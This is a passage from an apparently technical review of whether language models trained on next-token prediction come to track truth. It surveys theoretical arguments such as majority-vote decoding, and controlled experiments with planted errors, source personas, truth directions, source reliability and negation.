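2. Text is the product of causal processes, which include the events it describes as well as the thoughts of the people who wrote it.
3. Some text is hard to predict without modelling those processes.
4. So training rewards modelling them, and with them many facts.

Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". The results section of a scientific paper, for example, depends on what happened in the experiment.

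Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Suppose a line begins with 8,051 and the smaller prime comes first. That prime must be below 90, which leaves 24 candidates. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of about 3.2 nats on the smaller prime. A model that can factor 8,051 into 83 and 97 has a loss close to zero. The loss formula has no term for arithmetic, but arithmetic lowers the loss on this list because the list is correct.

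Text also contains mistakes, and Yudkowsky argues that models learn "to *predict* human error", not to imitate it. An actress who can predict your errors and perform them on stage need not be prone to them herself. For example, suppose a pupil forgets to carry and writes that 17 × 6 is 62. To predict this pupil's answer to a new problem, a model has to perform most of the steps of ordinary multiplication but leave out the carrying. It might therefore be able to work out the right answer while giving most of its probability to the wrong one.

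How much a model gains from knowing a fact depends on the writers it is predicting. The table compares the expected loss on the answer, in nats, for a model that lacks the fact and a model that has it. The questions are yes-or-no, the true answer is "yes" half the time, and the context offers no other clue to what the writer will answer.

| Share of written answers that are correct | Loss without the fact | Loss with the fact | Reduction |
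|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

When the writers are guessing, having the relevant fact does not help a model predict what they write. When they are right nine times in ten, having it roughly halves the loss. It helps just as much when they are wrong nine times in ten, as they might be in a collection of popular wrong answers to quiz questions, but training then rewards the model for having the fact and writing the opposite. The causal argument is therefore an argument for tracking truth, but it supports stating the truth only where the writers were mostly right.

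A fact usually affects a text through what the writer believes, so if a model can already infer that belief, the fact doesn't improve the prediction. For example, a model needs no information about brains to predict another page that repeats the myth about people using 10% of their brains. Facts help most where the writer's belief is hard to infer from other text, for instance because nobody has written about that particular sum or experiment before.

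Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but one pointed out that the task does not determine what kind of system the training produces. Another commenter, who defended the essay, granted that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a particular network can reach. The essay itself concedes that a GPT model will not learn to factor large numbers successfully, even though training would reward it for doing so.

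### Truth as a means of prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann's investor suggests a more general argument, which does not depend on how any particular text came about:

1. Systems that pursue a goal successfully often do so by means of accurate representations of the world.
2. Language models succeed at predicting varied text, and telling truth from falsehood may well help with that.
3. So it is a serious possibility that they track truth.

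They support the first premise with decision theory, in which an agent chooses by combining beliefs with desires and doesn't need to value belief for its own sake. They also cite philosophers who hold that true beliefs help creatures act successfully, and quote Quine's remark that creatures who are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a standard explanation of why the models succeed, which is that they represent certain features of the world and use those representations to choose what text to output. It cites evidence that models represent space and colour.

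Geography shows why this could be efficient. A thousand cities have 499,500 distances between them. A network could store each distance it sees, or store two coordinates per city and compute the distances. The coordinates take up far less room and also give the right answer for pairs of cities that no training text compares. Made-up distances generally could not be reduced to coordinates this way.

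Levinstein and Herrmann keep their conclusion weak. They say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, and they describe two ways the pressure toward accuracy can fail. In some situations an agent does better with inaccurate beliefs, as in evolutionary models where misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage. In others it does better without beliefs, because a fixed response works better than learning about the environment and acting on what it learns. Stock phrases may be an example of the second kind, since a model can complete "I hope this email finds you" without any view about anyone's health.

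A harder problem is that other properties nearly coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, such as "true and commonly believed", "believed by most Westerners" and "asserted in textbooks". They were warning about probes, small classifiers trained to read truth or falsehood from a network's internal activations. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth could still score well on ordinary test sentences.

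For predicting what people write, whether a claim is commonly believed is often more useful than whether it is true, because common belief affects what they write more directly. The two differ for misconceptions, and also for questions that nobody has considered, where there is no common belief to copy and a model has to work out an answer. The argument that good prediction requires tracking truth is therefore strongest for new combinations of well-understood things, such as an unfamiliar sum or route, and weakest for claims that many people repeat.

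Finding information about truth inside a network does not show that the network represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. They illustrate the second condition with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can predict prices accurately by reversing whatever the uncle says, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because he does not trade on them. Similarly, researchers might extract the truth from a network that does not use it when generating text.

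### Decoding as a majority vote

The arguments so far concern what goes on inside the network. Another argument locates the tendency in decoding, and it works even if the network does nothing but copy frequencies:

1. People who get something right give the same answer, because there is one fact to agree on.
2. People who get it wrong tend to give different answers.
3. So the true answer is often the most common single answer, even when most answers are wrong.
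4. A model that has learned the frequencies, and whose decoding rule picks the likeliest answer, will then be right more often than the people it learned from.

Suppose that 40% of the texts that answer a question give the true answer, and the other 60% are divided among ten errors at 6% each. Sampling from a perfect copy of this distribution gives the truth 40% of the time. Greedy decoding gives it every time, because 40% is the largest share. Now suppose that the 60% all repeat one misconception. Sampling still gives the truth 40% of the time, but greedy decoding never does. Intermediate temperatures move accuracy in opposite directions in the two cases:

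| Temperature | Accuracy with ten errors at 6% each | Accuracy with one misconception at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 12% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

The truth has to be more common than any single error. That takes a share above 9.1% if there are ten equally common errors, and more than half if everyone who is wrong makes the same error.

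Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their setting, $k$ experts answer questions, and a randomly chosen expert supplies each answer in the training data. If $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, a model that minimises the cross-entropy loss learns the average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

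Each answer receives a score, and the model "transcends" the experts if its expected score is higher than the best expert's. Plain sampling cannot achieve this, because the expected score of an answer sampled from the average of the experts' distributions is the average of their expected scores, which cannot exceed the highest.

The model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would. If true answers score 1 and all others score 0, then, ignoring ties, the truth must be the most common answer on a larger share of questions than the most accurate writer gets right. The theorem does not establish that text meets this condition.

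Zhang and colleagues prove that two kinds of corpus meet the condition. In one, a single expert picks an answer at random with some probability and otherwise answers correctly. If there are 11 possible answers and the expert picks at random 90% of the time, it gives the correct answer only 18% of the time, but it gives each wrong answer only 8% of the time, so greedy decoding always picks the correct one.

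In the other, experts have different specialities. For example, three writers might each know the answers to a different third of the questions and guess among ten answers on the rest. Each writer is right 40% of the time. On any question, the true answer has a 40% share of their combined answers, while each of the nine wrong ones has under 7%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer, so it combines the three specialities and gets every question right.

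Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the next character in records of online games by players below a certain rating, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that a vote removes individual players' blunders. For the network trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

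A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They also found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cut-off. This could be because the players share errors, which a vote can't remove, but variety also falls when players agree on good moves.

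Zhang and colleagues also found that low temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The passage contains the answer to each question, so this result is more about reading than about recalling facts. They present the effect as the removal of errors and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

One complication in applying the theorem to real text is that a language model chooses one token at a time, not a whole answer. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the true year of an event, 1902, and 6% to each of the ten years from 1890 to 1899. If the tokeniser splits years in half, the first token is "18" with probability 60%. Greedy decoding picks "18" and so always gives a wrong year, although 1902 is by far the most probable answer. Sampling many complete answers and taking the most common one would avoid this.

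The vote also counts every text, whether or not it reflects an independent judgment. In a corpus of 100 answers with the same shares as before, 40 are true and each error appears six times. If websites repost one of those errors 35 times, it has 41 votes and beats the true answer. Copying can therefore turn one person's random mistake into a shared misconception.

### What each argument assumes about the corpus

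The bullshit argument does not depend on what the training corpus contains. It would apply equally to a model trained on an error-free encyclopaedia and to one trained on astrology columns, so it gives no basis for predicting which would be more accurate.

The causal argument holds only if text varies with the facts in ways that the surrounding words do not already reveal. Writers can be unreliable as long as they are not merely guessing, but for the model to state the truth as well as track it, they must be right more often than wrong in that context. The argument from usefulness holds only if the corpus contains many questions that a model cannot answer by repetition, so that working out the answer predicts the text better than remembering what people usually say. True statements must also share a structure that the network can learn.

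The voting argument can work without that structure, and even without a majority of correct writers, but only if errors are scattered both across people and across the tokens at which the model has to choose.

A corpus can satisfy some of these assumptions and not others. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but now attribute most of them to a bacterium or to common painkillers. In a corpus dominated by older books, a vote among the texts would favour the old explanation. Training on the newer papers would still reward a network for learning about the bacterium, and a prompt that resembled those papers could elicit the correct account. Researchers can separate these effects by training models from scratch on text while controlling how many errors it contains and whether those errors agree with each other.

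## Controlled experiments: models trained on known mixtures of true and false text

Unlike with text from the web, researchers who write their own training corpus know which and how many of its statements are false, and whether the errors follow a rule. Several groups have therefore planted errors in a corpus, trained models on it with the ordinary next-token objective, and checked when the models favoured the true statements.

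### Random errors and shared errors

The simplest planted error is noise. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on web text, replacing some of the tokens it had to predict with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. In the most extreme run, half of these tokens were random, but the model still saw as much correct text as it did without the noise. Its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats, which they describe as a modest increase.

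The size of the increase in loss suggests that the model learned the mixture of real text and noise instead of filtering out the noise. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would put half of its probability on real text and spread the other half thinly over the whole vocabulary. Halving the probability of every real token adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The observed increase was 0.72, so the model apparently also learned nearly everything that a model trained on clean text would have learned.

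Training at this noise level was unstable until Peng and Jin used twelve times as many examples for each update. Averaging over more examples helps because random errors push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct tokens push them in the same direction.

Errors that resemble each other don't cancel in this way. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that had learned to add long numbers and were then trained further on 19-digit sums, some with wrong answers. The models still performed well when random answers replaced up to 80% of the correct ones. But when the wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, it was less accurate than a model trained on the same number of random errors.

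### One correct solution and one wrong one

Konstantin Krestnikov runs a more direct test in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using training text that contradicts itself on every question. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice with a step-by-step solution, once correct and once wrong. The model with the lowest possible loss would assign each kind of solution a probability of 50%, so any preference for the correct one must come from how a real network learns.

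Krestnikov varied whether the errors followed a consistent rule. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for instance, correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random condition, a step goes wrong in an arbitrary way, and the answer might be 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the wrong answers to all problems of one type follow the same false rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5, and a model that has learned the rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem as easily as the right one.

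Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a wrong one is misleading when the errors are random. Suppose a corpus contains correct and wrong solutions equally often, a given problem has 12 equally likely wrong solutions, and the model has not memorized which solution it saw. If the model matches the frequencies in the corpus, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then twelve times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the model is just as likely to write a wrong solution as the correct one. Adding more possible errors would increase this ratio without making the model any more truthful.

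Krestnikov fixes this by listing every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and adding up their probabilities. If $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c + f_1 + \dots + f_n}$$

A model that matches the frequencies now scores exactly 50%, regardless of how many errors are possible or whether it has memorized the one it was trained on. The table gives the correct solution's share in percent, averaged over four training runs for each model size.

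| Parameters | Random errors, counting all possible errors | Random errors, counting only the one in the corpus | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 49.3 |

The coherent column covers only problems whose two solutions are equally long, because shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities.

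A model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when compared with random errors, nine percentage points above chance. This advantage looks three times as large if only the error that appears in the corpus is counted. Training on a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, raised the correct solution's share to 59.4%.

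Small networks put some probability on strings they have never seen, and the sum counts all of those as errors, so the smaller models' low shares do not mean that they favoured falsehoods. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without any errors, the smallest gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On the second corpus, the advantage for correct solutions appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

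When the errors followed one consistent false rule, correct solutions had no advantage at any model size, and the models favored whichever rule was more frequent. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of pairs. Correct solutions did keep an advantage over random errors, even when the errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

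Splitting probability among many errors biases the pairwise comparison, but it does help models produce correct answers in greedy decoding, as expected from the voting argument. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

In these corpora, random errors were harder to predict and more varied than coherent ones. To study predictability more directly, Krestnikov scored models against the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed only the method for choosing which error to include in the corpus. In the learnable version, the wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus one of ten offsets from a table. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determines the offset, so a model can learn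 to predict the error. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were not in their training data.

| How the corpus chose the error | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, by a rule no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the sum of two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
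| One false rule throughout, with a single possible error | 49.3–50.7% |
| No errors in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

The more easily a model could predict the error, the smaller the correct solution's share was. A deterministic rule that no model learned had about the same effect as random choice, so the effect depended on whether the network could find the pattern.

In the 474-million-parameter model, roughly 43% of the probability was on the correct answer, 24% on the error that the corpus would have used, and 33% on other errors. The correct answer still had about 65% when compared with only the corpus's error, so a share below 50% doesn't show that these models preferred the false answer. The model's arithmetic predictions may simply have been less certain. Krestnikov could not distinguish this explanation from a shift toward the false system, and notes that the random and learnable corpora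 did not contain the same problems.

### Withdrawn claims, an exception and limits

"Compression" in the paper's title refers to an explanation that the current version no longer claims to have shown. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding a shorter encoding of the corpus. Correct solutions can be encoded as a few rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one. This suggests that a model should assign less probability to a false system the longer the system's description is. The first version of the paper reported evidence of this effect.

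Two experiments seemed to support this claim until Krestnikov counted all the possible errors:

- In one, each problem's error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised the share of pairs in which the correct solution won from 47% to 79%. Its share of the total probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.
- In the other, a false multiplication rule added an offset from a table, and the table grew from one entry to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the single error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against all possible errors, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

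Krestnikov also withdrew two claims. The first was that models disfavour the truth when errors are coherent, a result that arose because the false solutions were shorter. The second was that models of every size disfavour random errors.

The table with one entry is an exception to the main finding. It adds the same offset every time, which is a single consistent false rule, yet the correct solution still scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. It may matter that this rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested any explanation.

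The experiments are also limited in scale and subject. The largest model had 3.08 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, and the larger models were trained on less than half of their corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design showed almost no advantage for correct solutions (51.2%), so the effect may depend partly on architecture.

Krestnikov also tested models on Wikipedia paragraphs. When half of the paragraphs contained one consistent substitution, such as "Japan" for every "France", models did not prefer the originals. Random substitutions were impossible to assess, because even a paragraph with one name to replace had about 2,800 possible false versions. A model trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original just 5.6% of the total probability, too little for the test to detect a preference. The clean evidence that networks resist random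 errors therefore comes from mathematics, where true answers follow unusually compact rules.

### Groups of truthful sources

In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing in a problem indicated whether a correct or a wrong solution would follow. Most real text contains clues to whether it is true, such as its style or its other claims. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models use these clues to represent truth. In this account, the training text comes from many sources, and the truthful ones resemble each other, perhaps because they write formally or agree on certain facts. A model can lower its loss by grouping them into a "persona" and using it to predict what a source will write about a new topic.

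They tested this with small networks trained from scratch on equations. Each equation names its source and uses an invented operator with two interpretations, one of which counts as true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, but sources that treat it as subtraction give 1. In one corpus, some sources are right at least 80% of the time on every operator and others at most 20%. In a comparison corpus, different sources are right about different operators, so no group is truthful overall.

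Joshi and colleagues then tested the network on equations from sources whose use of one operator it had never seen. When trained on the first corpus, the network gave the true answer for a source that had been truthful on the other three operators and the false answer for one that had been untruthful. When trained on the comparison corpus, it gave false answers even for the most truthful source, although that corpus also contained true answers for every operator, because the most similar source in training had been wrong about the operator being tested.

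The network also appeared to compute both answers. Probes could recover the true answer for 92–100% of equations and the false one for 79–96%, regardless of which source the equation named. The corresponding figures for the answer to an unrelated operation were at most 48% and 25%. This supports the idea that a network can track the truth while predicting false text.

The evidence from a larger model is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a Stanford model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. A classifier given only the model's activations on a question could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful (an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% is perfect). Further training on truthful answers raised the share of unrelated questions the model answered truthfully from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. Training on untruthful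 answers lowered that share to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it.

However, "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could raise its score by learning to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which features define the persona, or whether a model with this persona understands truthfulness in any robust sense.

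### True statements in each other's company

A persona can depend on superficial clues such as formal language. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model would learn to represent truth without such clues. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For instance, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear in a text just after the claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

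They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent (0.090% of pairs instead of 0.044%). This is weak evidence about falsehoods, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. For example, an accurate report that nobody died would contain a "false" event.

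The main experiment uses a toy world in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible attributes. The model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

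Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much this helps. Suppose a model has memorised the right attributes but makes no use of the first pair. The best it can do is to give the right second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and divide the rest among the others. If there are many attributes, its expected loss on the last token is approximately

$$L_{\text{ignore}} \approx -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

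A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading has no loss on the true ones, because it knows the answer. On the false ones it can only guess, with a loss of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Its expected loss is

$$L_{\text{infer}} = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$L_{\text{ignore}} - L_{\text{infer}} \approx -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This difference is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty about whether a text is true or false. Inferring truth can lower the model's loss by at most this amount, which is 0.69 nats when half of the texts are true, 0.50 when 80% are, 0.056 when 99% are and zero when all are. Distinguishing true from false in this way therefore doesn't lower the loss on a corpus without falsehoods.

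Training went through two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true texts, a one-layer network memorised the right attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted them even after a false first pair. A *truth direction*, which separates true from false texts in the network's internal activations, appeared only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute after a false pair. The truth direction took longer to emerge when false texts were rarer. It still emerged when 99.9% of texts were true, but not when all of them were, at least in networks whose parameters were all trainable.

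Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified network does this. It combines the attribute it predicts with the one in the text, using opposite signs. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector of activations. A standard step called normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains of the short one, including the prediction for the second subject. The network's prediction is therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

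"True" in this toy world means the attribute that usually goes with a subject in the data. If most texts gave Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" would be the true attribute, and the network would learn to treat "Canberra" as a sign of an unreliable text. Telling the two groups of texts apart can improve prediction even if neither group is more accurate. If the false texts all followed a second fixed set of attributes instead of random ones, the improvement would be the same, and nothing in the data would mark either group as true.

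Small transformers went through the same phases when trained on ordinary sentences about people and places, paired so that both were true or both were false. Ravfogel and colleagues then tested two released models. In statements about which language somebody speaks, Meta's Llama-3-8B gave the correct language about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Shifting its activations from the average for false sentences toward the average for true ones tended to raise that probability again, so the truth direction affects what the model writes.

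The other model was Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved during training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%. Over the same period, a classifier that used the model's activations to predict whether the preceding statements were true improved from a score of 0.59 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance). But the two phases overlapped, and normalisation did not appear to create the truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their mechanism as one possibility and do not claim that large models use it.

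### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn which named sources are reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this by training the base model GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The training data also included unattributed text that confirmed one source or the other for 40 of the chatbots. When asked about the remaining 20, the model repeated TechNews's description 98% of the time if the unattributed text had always agreed with TechNews, 92% if it had agreed with TechNews three times in four, and 60% if it had agreed with the two sources equally often.

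Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability also changes how a model learns from new text. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that assigned made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Separate questions and answers about the made-up names agreed with every statement that had the first tag and with none that had the second.

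In a second stage, the model saw only new statements with the same two tags, and nothing to confirm or contradict them. Its later answers agreed with the new statements more often when those statements had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Training in the second stage did not reward this difference, since the loss was nearly the same for both kinds of statement. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this result and the GPT-3 one as inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the other training data.

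Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew with model size. They also found a weak version in a small network trained from scratch on a number task, so the effect does not require earlier training on human text. They have no conclusive explanation for it. In a more direct test, they asked the model for the name of the person behind an alias. It did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which does not fit the simple explanation that the model trusts the reliable tag more.

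A source's reputation could also outweigh the evidence about particular statements. When the first tag was right 95% of the time, the model accepted its occasional wrong statements more than the unreliable tag's occasional right ones, even though the questions and answers in training contradicted those wrong statements and supported the right ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could similarly come to treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable if enough other text appears to support them.

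Models seem to have acquired such preferences from ordinary training text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with each version of the facts written in a different style. The model gave the newspaper-style facts a higher probability than the novel-style facts in 64% of comparisons, and favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text in 60%. Each style had one version of every fact, repeated equally often, so the preference did not arise from probability being split among many errors.

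To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and varied how often other biographies agreed with each. The model favoured neither group when both had equal support, but when one had more, the model came to favour it for people with no other evidence about them. Changing the amount of support could also cancel or reverse the model's existing preferences. The model thus learned to favour sources that agreed with the majority of its text, which helps only if the majority is right.

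Source labels can help a model even when they don't separate true text from false. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes training on a corpus that was seven-eighths junk, in the form of random facts. The junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies Wikipedia, recovered part of the loss, even though no one told the models what the marker meant.

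Models do not always apply such trust sensibly to sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after reading a prediction from a source that the prompt described as right 25% of the time, no better than chance. Their answers still shifted toward the source's prediction, even when the prompt put its accuracy at 0%, which should have ruled that answer out.

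### When the true pattern is easier to predict

The exchange argument about the loss formula helps explain why these experiments agree. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which interpretation of each operator to call true, so swapping the labels would leave their corpus and results essentially unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues' network would have learned any other fixed pairing of subjects and attributes. In both cases, the models learned to distinguish groups of texts because this improved their predictions, and the experimenters labeled one of those groups "true".

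Krestnikov's random errors are different, because such a swap would change what a network can learn. True statements gained an advantage over these errors, but most of it disappeared or reversed once the errors also followed a pattern that the network could learn. The exception with a single offset shows that it is not fully understood which errors remove the advantage. Still, the common finding is that models trained on next-token prediction learn whatever helps prediction, and favour truth only when true statements are more predictable. How often that is the case in real text depends on what proportion of its errors are isolated mistakes rather than shared beliefs, which none of these experiments measured.

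## Theory of negation and logical error: small changes in text that reverse truth

"The difference was not significant" and "The difference was now significant" differ by one letter, but if one is true of an experiment, the other is false. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small element and have opposite truth values. Minimal pairs are a severe test of any tendency toward truth because most of the clues a model could use to recognise a true sentence, such as its topic, vocabulary and style, are the same in both.

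### One word in the loss

Negation is one of several small changes that can reverse the truth of a text:

| Change | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whales are not fish | Whales are fish |
| Quantifier | Some prime numbers are even | No prime numbers are even |
| Direction of an effect | Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer | Smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer |
| Step in a proof | If −2x < 6, then x > −3 | If −2x < 6, then x < −3 |

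The token that decides the truth has the same weight in the loss as any other. Suppose that in some context the next word is "raises" in half of the papers and "lowers" in the other half. A model that cannot predict which has a loss of 0.69 nats at that word, and learning the direction of the effect would remove it. Learning whether an author prefers "big" or "large" would reduce the loss by the same amount if the two were equally common. In a paper of 5,000 tokens, either reduction lowers the average loss per token by about 0.00014 nats.

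The false version can also be the more common one. If authors write "not significant" twenty times as often as "now significant", a model with no other information has a loss 3.0 nats higher on "now" than on "not", even when "now" is correct.

Training does push a model to process negation correctly, because later words often depend on it. Suppose 90% of texts continue "The drug was not effective, so the company" with "abandoned" and 10% with "launched", and that the shares are reversed without the "not". If the two openings are equally common, a model that ignores "not" has a loss of 0.69 nats on the verb, and a model that uses it has a loss of 0.33. This pressure is weaker where the text would continue much the same either way, as an article about whales might after either sentence in the table.

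A wrong step in a proof does more damage than a wrong sentence in most prose, because later steps rely on it. If one inequality is reversed, the conclusion can be false even when every later step follows correctly from the one before.

### Strong hallucinations

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models are bound to make logical errors because of the kind of probability they assign. They define a *strong hallucination* as an error that does not depend on the facts. Let $\mu(p \mid E)$ be the probability a model gives a statement $p$ after a prompt $E$. The model strongly hallucinates $p$ if $\mu(p \mid E)$ differs significantly from the probability of $p$ given $E$ in every logically possible state of the world.

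In one example, researchers asked Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, whether "A young girl rides her bike" entails "This little girl is riding her bike". They instructed it to answer "entailment" if the second sentence could not be false when the first was true. The model wrote that the second sentence could not be false but then answered "neutral", so its reasoning was wrong regardless of any facts about the girl.

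Their first proof concerns a sentence $\varphi$ and its negation $\neg\varphi$. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible strings, so if any other string has some probability,

$$\mu(\varphi) + \mu(\neg\varphi) < 1$$

But in every possible world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the probabilities that they are true must add up to 1. Asher and Bhar conclude that the model must strongly hallucinate. They make a similar argument about logical truths such as "It is not the case that whales are fish and whales are not fish". Each of these must have a probability of 1, but there are infinitely many of them, and the model divides a total probability of 1 among strings, so it cannot assign 1 to each.

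They connect this to betting. Suppose a model gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.3 and $\neg\varphi$ a probability of 0.1. If these were its degrees of belief, it should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if neither sentence is true. Since one of them must be true, the ticket never pays.

### The chance of writing a sentence

The remaining 60% is the probability that the model writes something other than these two sentences, not a belief that both are false. Wagner and Abend drew this distinction between a sentence being written and its being true.

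People would fail the same test. The chance that the next sentence in a historian's book is "Paris is the capital of France" may be one in ten thousand, and the chance of "Paris is not the capital of France" is even smaller. These probabilities sum to nearly zero, even though the historian has no doubt that Paris is the capital. To satisfy the condition on logical truths, the historian would have to be certain to write every one of them next. The proof therefore shows that string probabilities are not degrees of belief, but it doesn't show that the model holds incoherent beliefs or will write contradictions.

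A fairer test is to ask the model about each sentence and compare the answers. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, and 0.4 when asked whether Paris is not the capital. These add up to 1.3, but they should add up to 1. The proof neither requires this kind of inconsistency nor rules it out, so how often it happens has to be measured.

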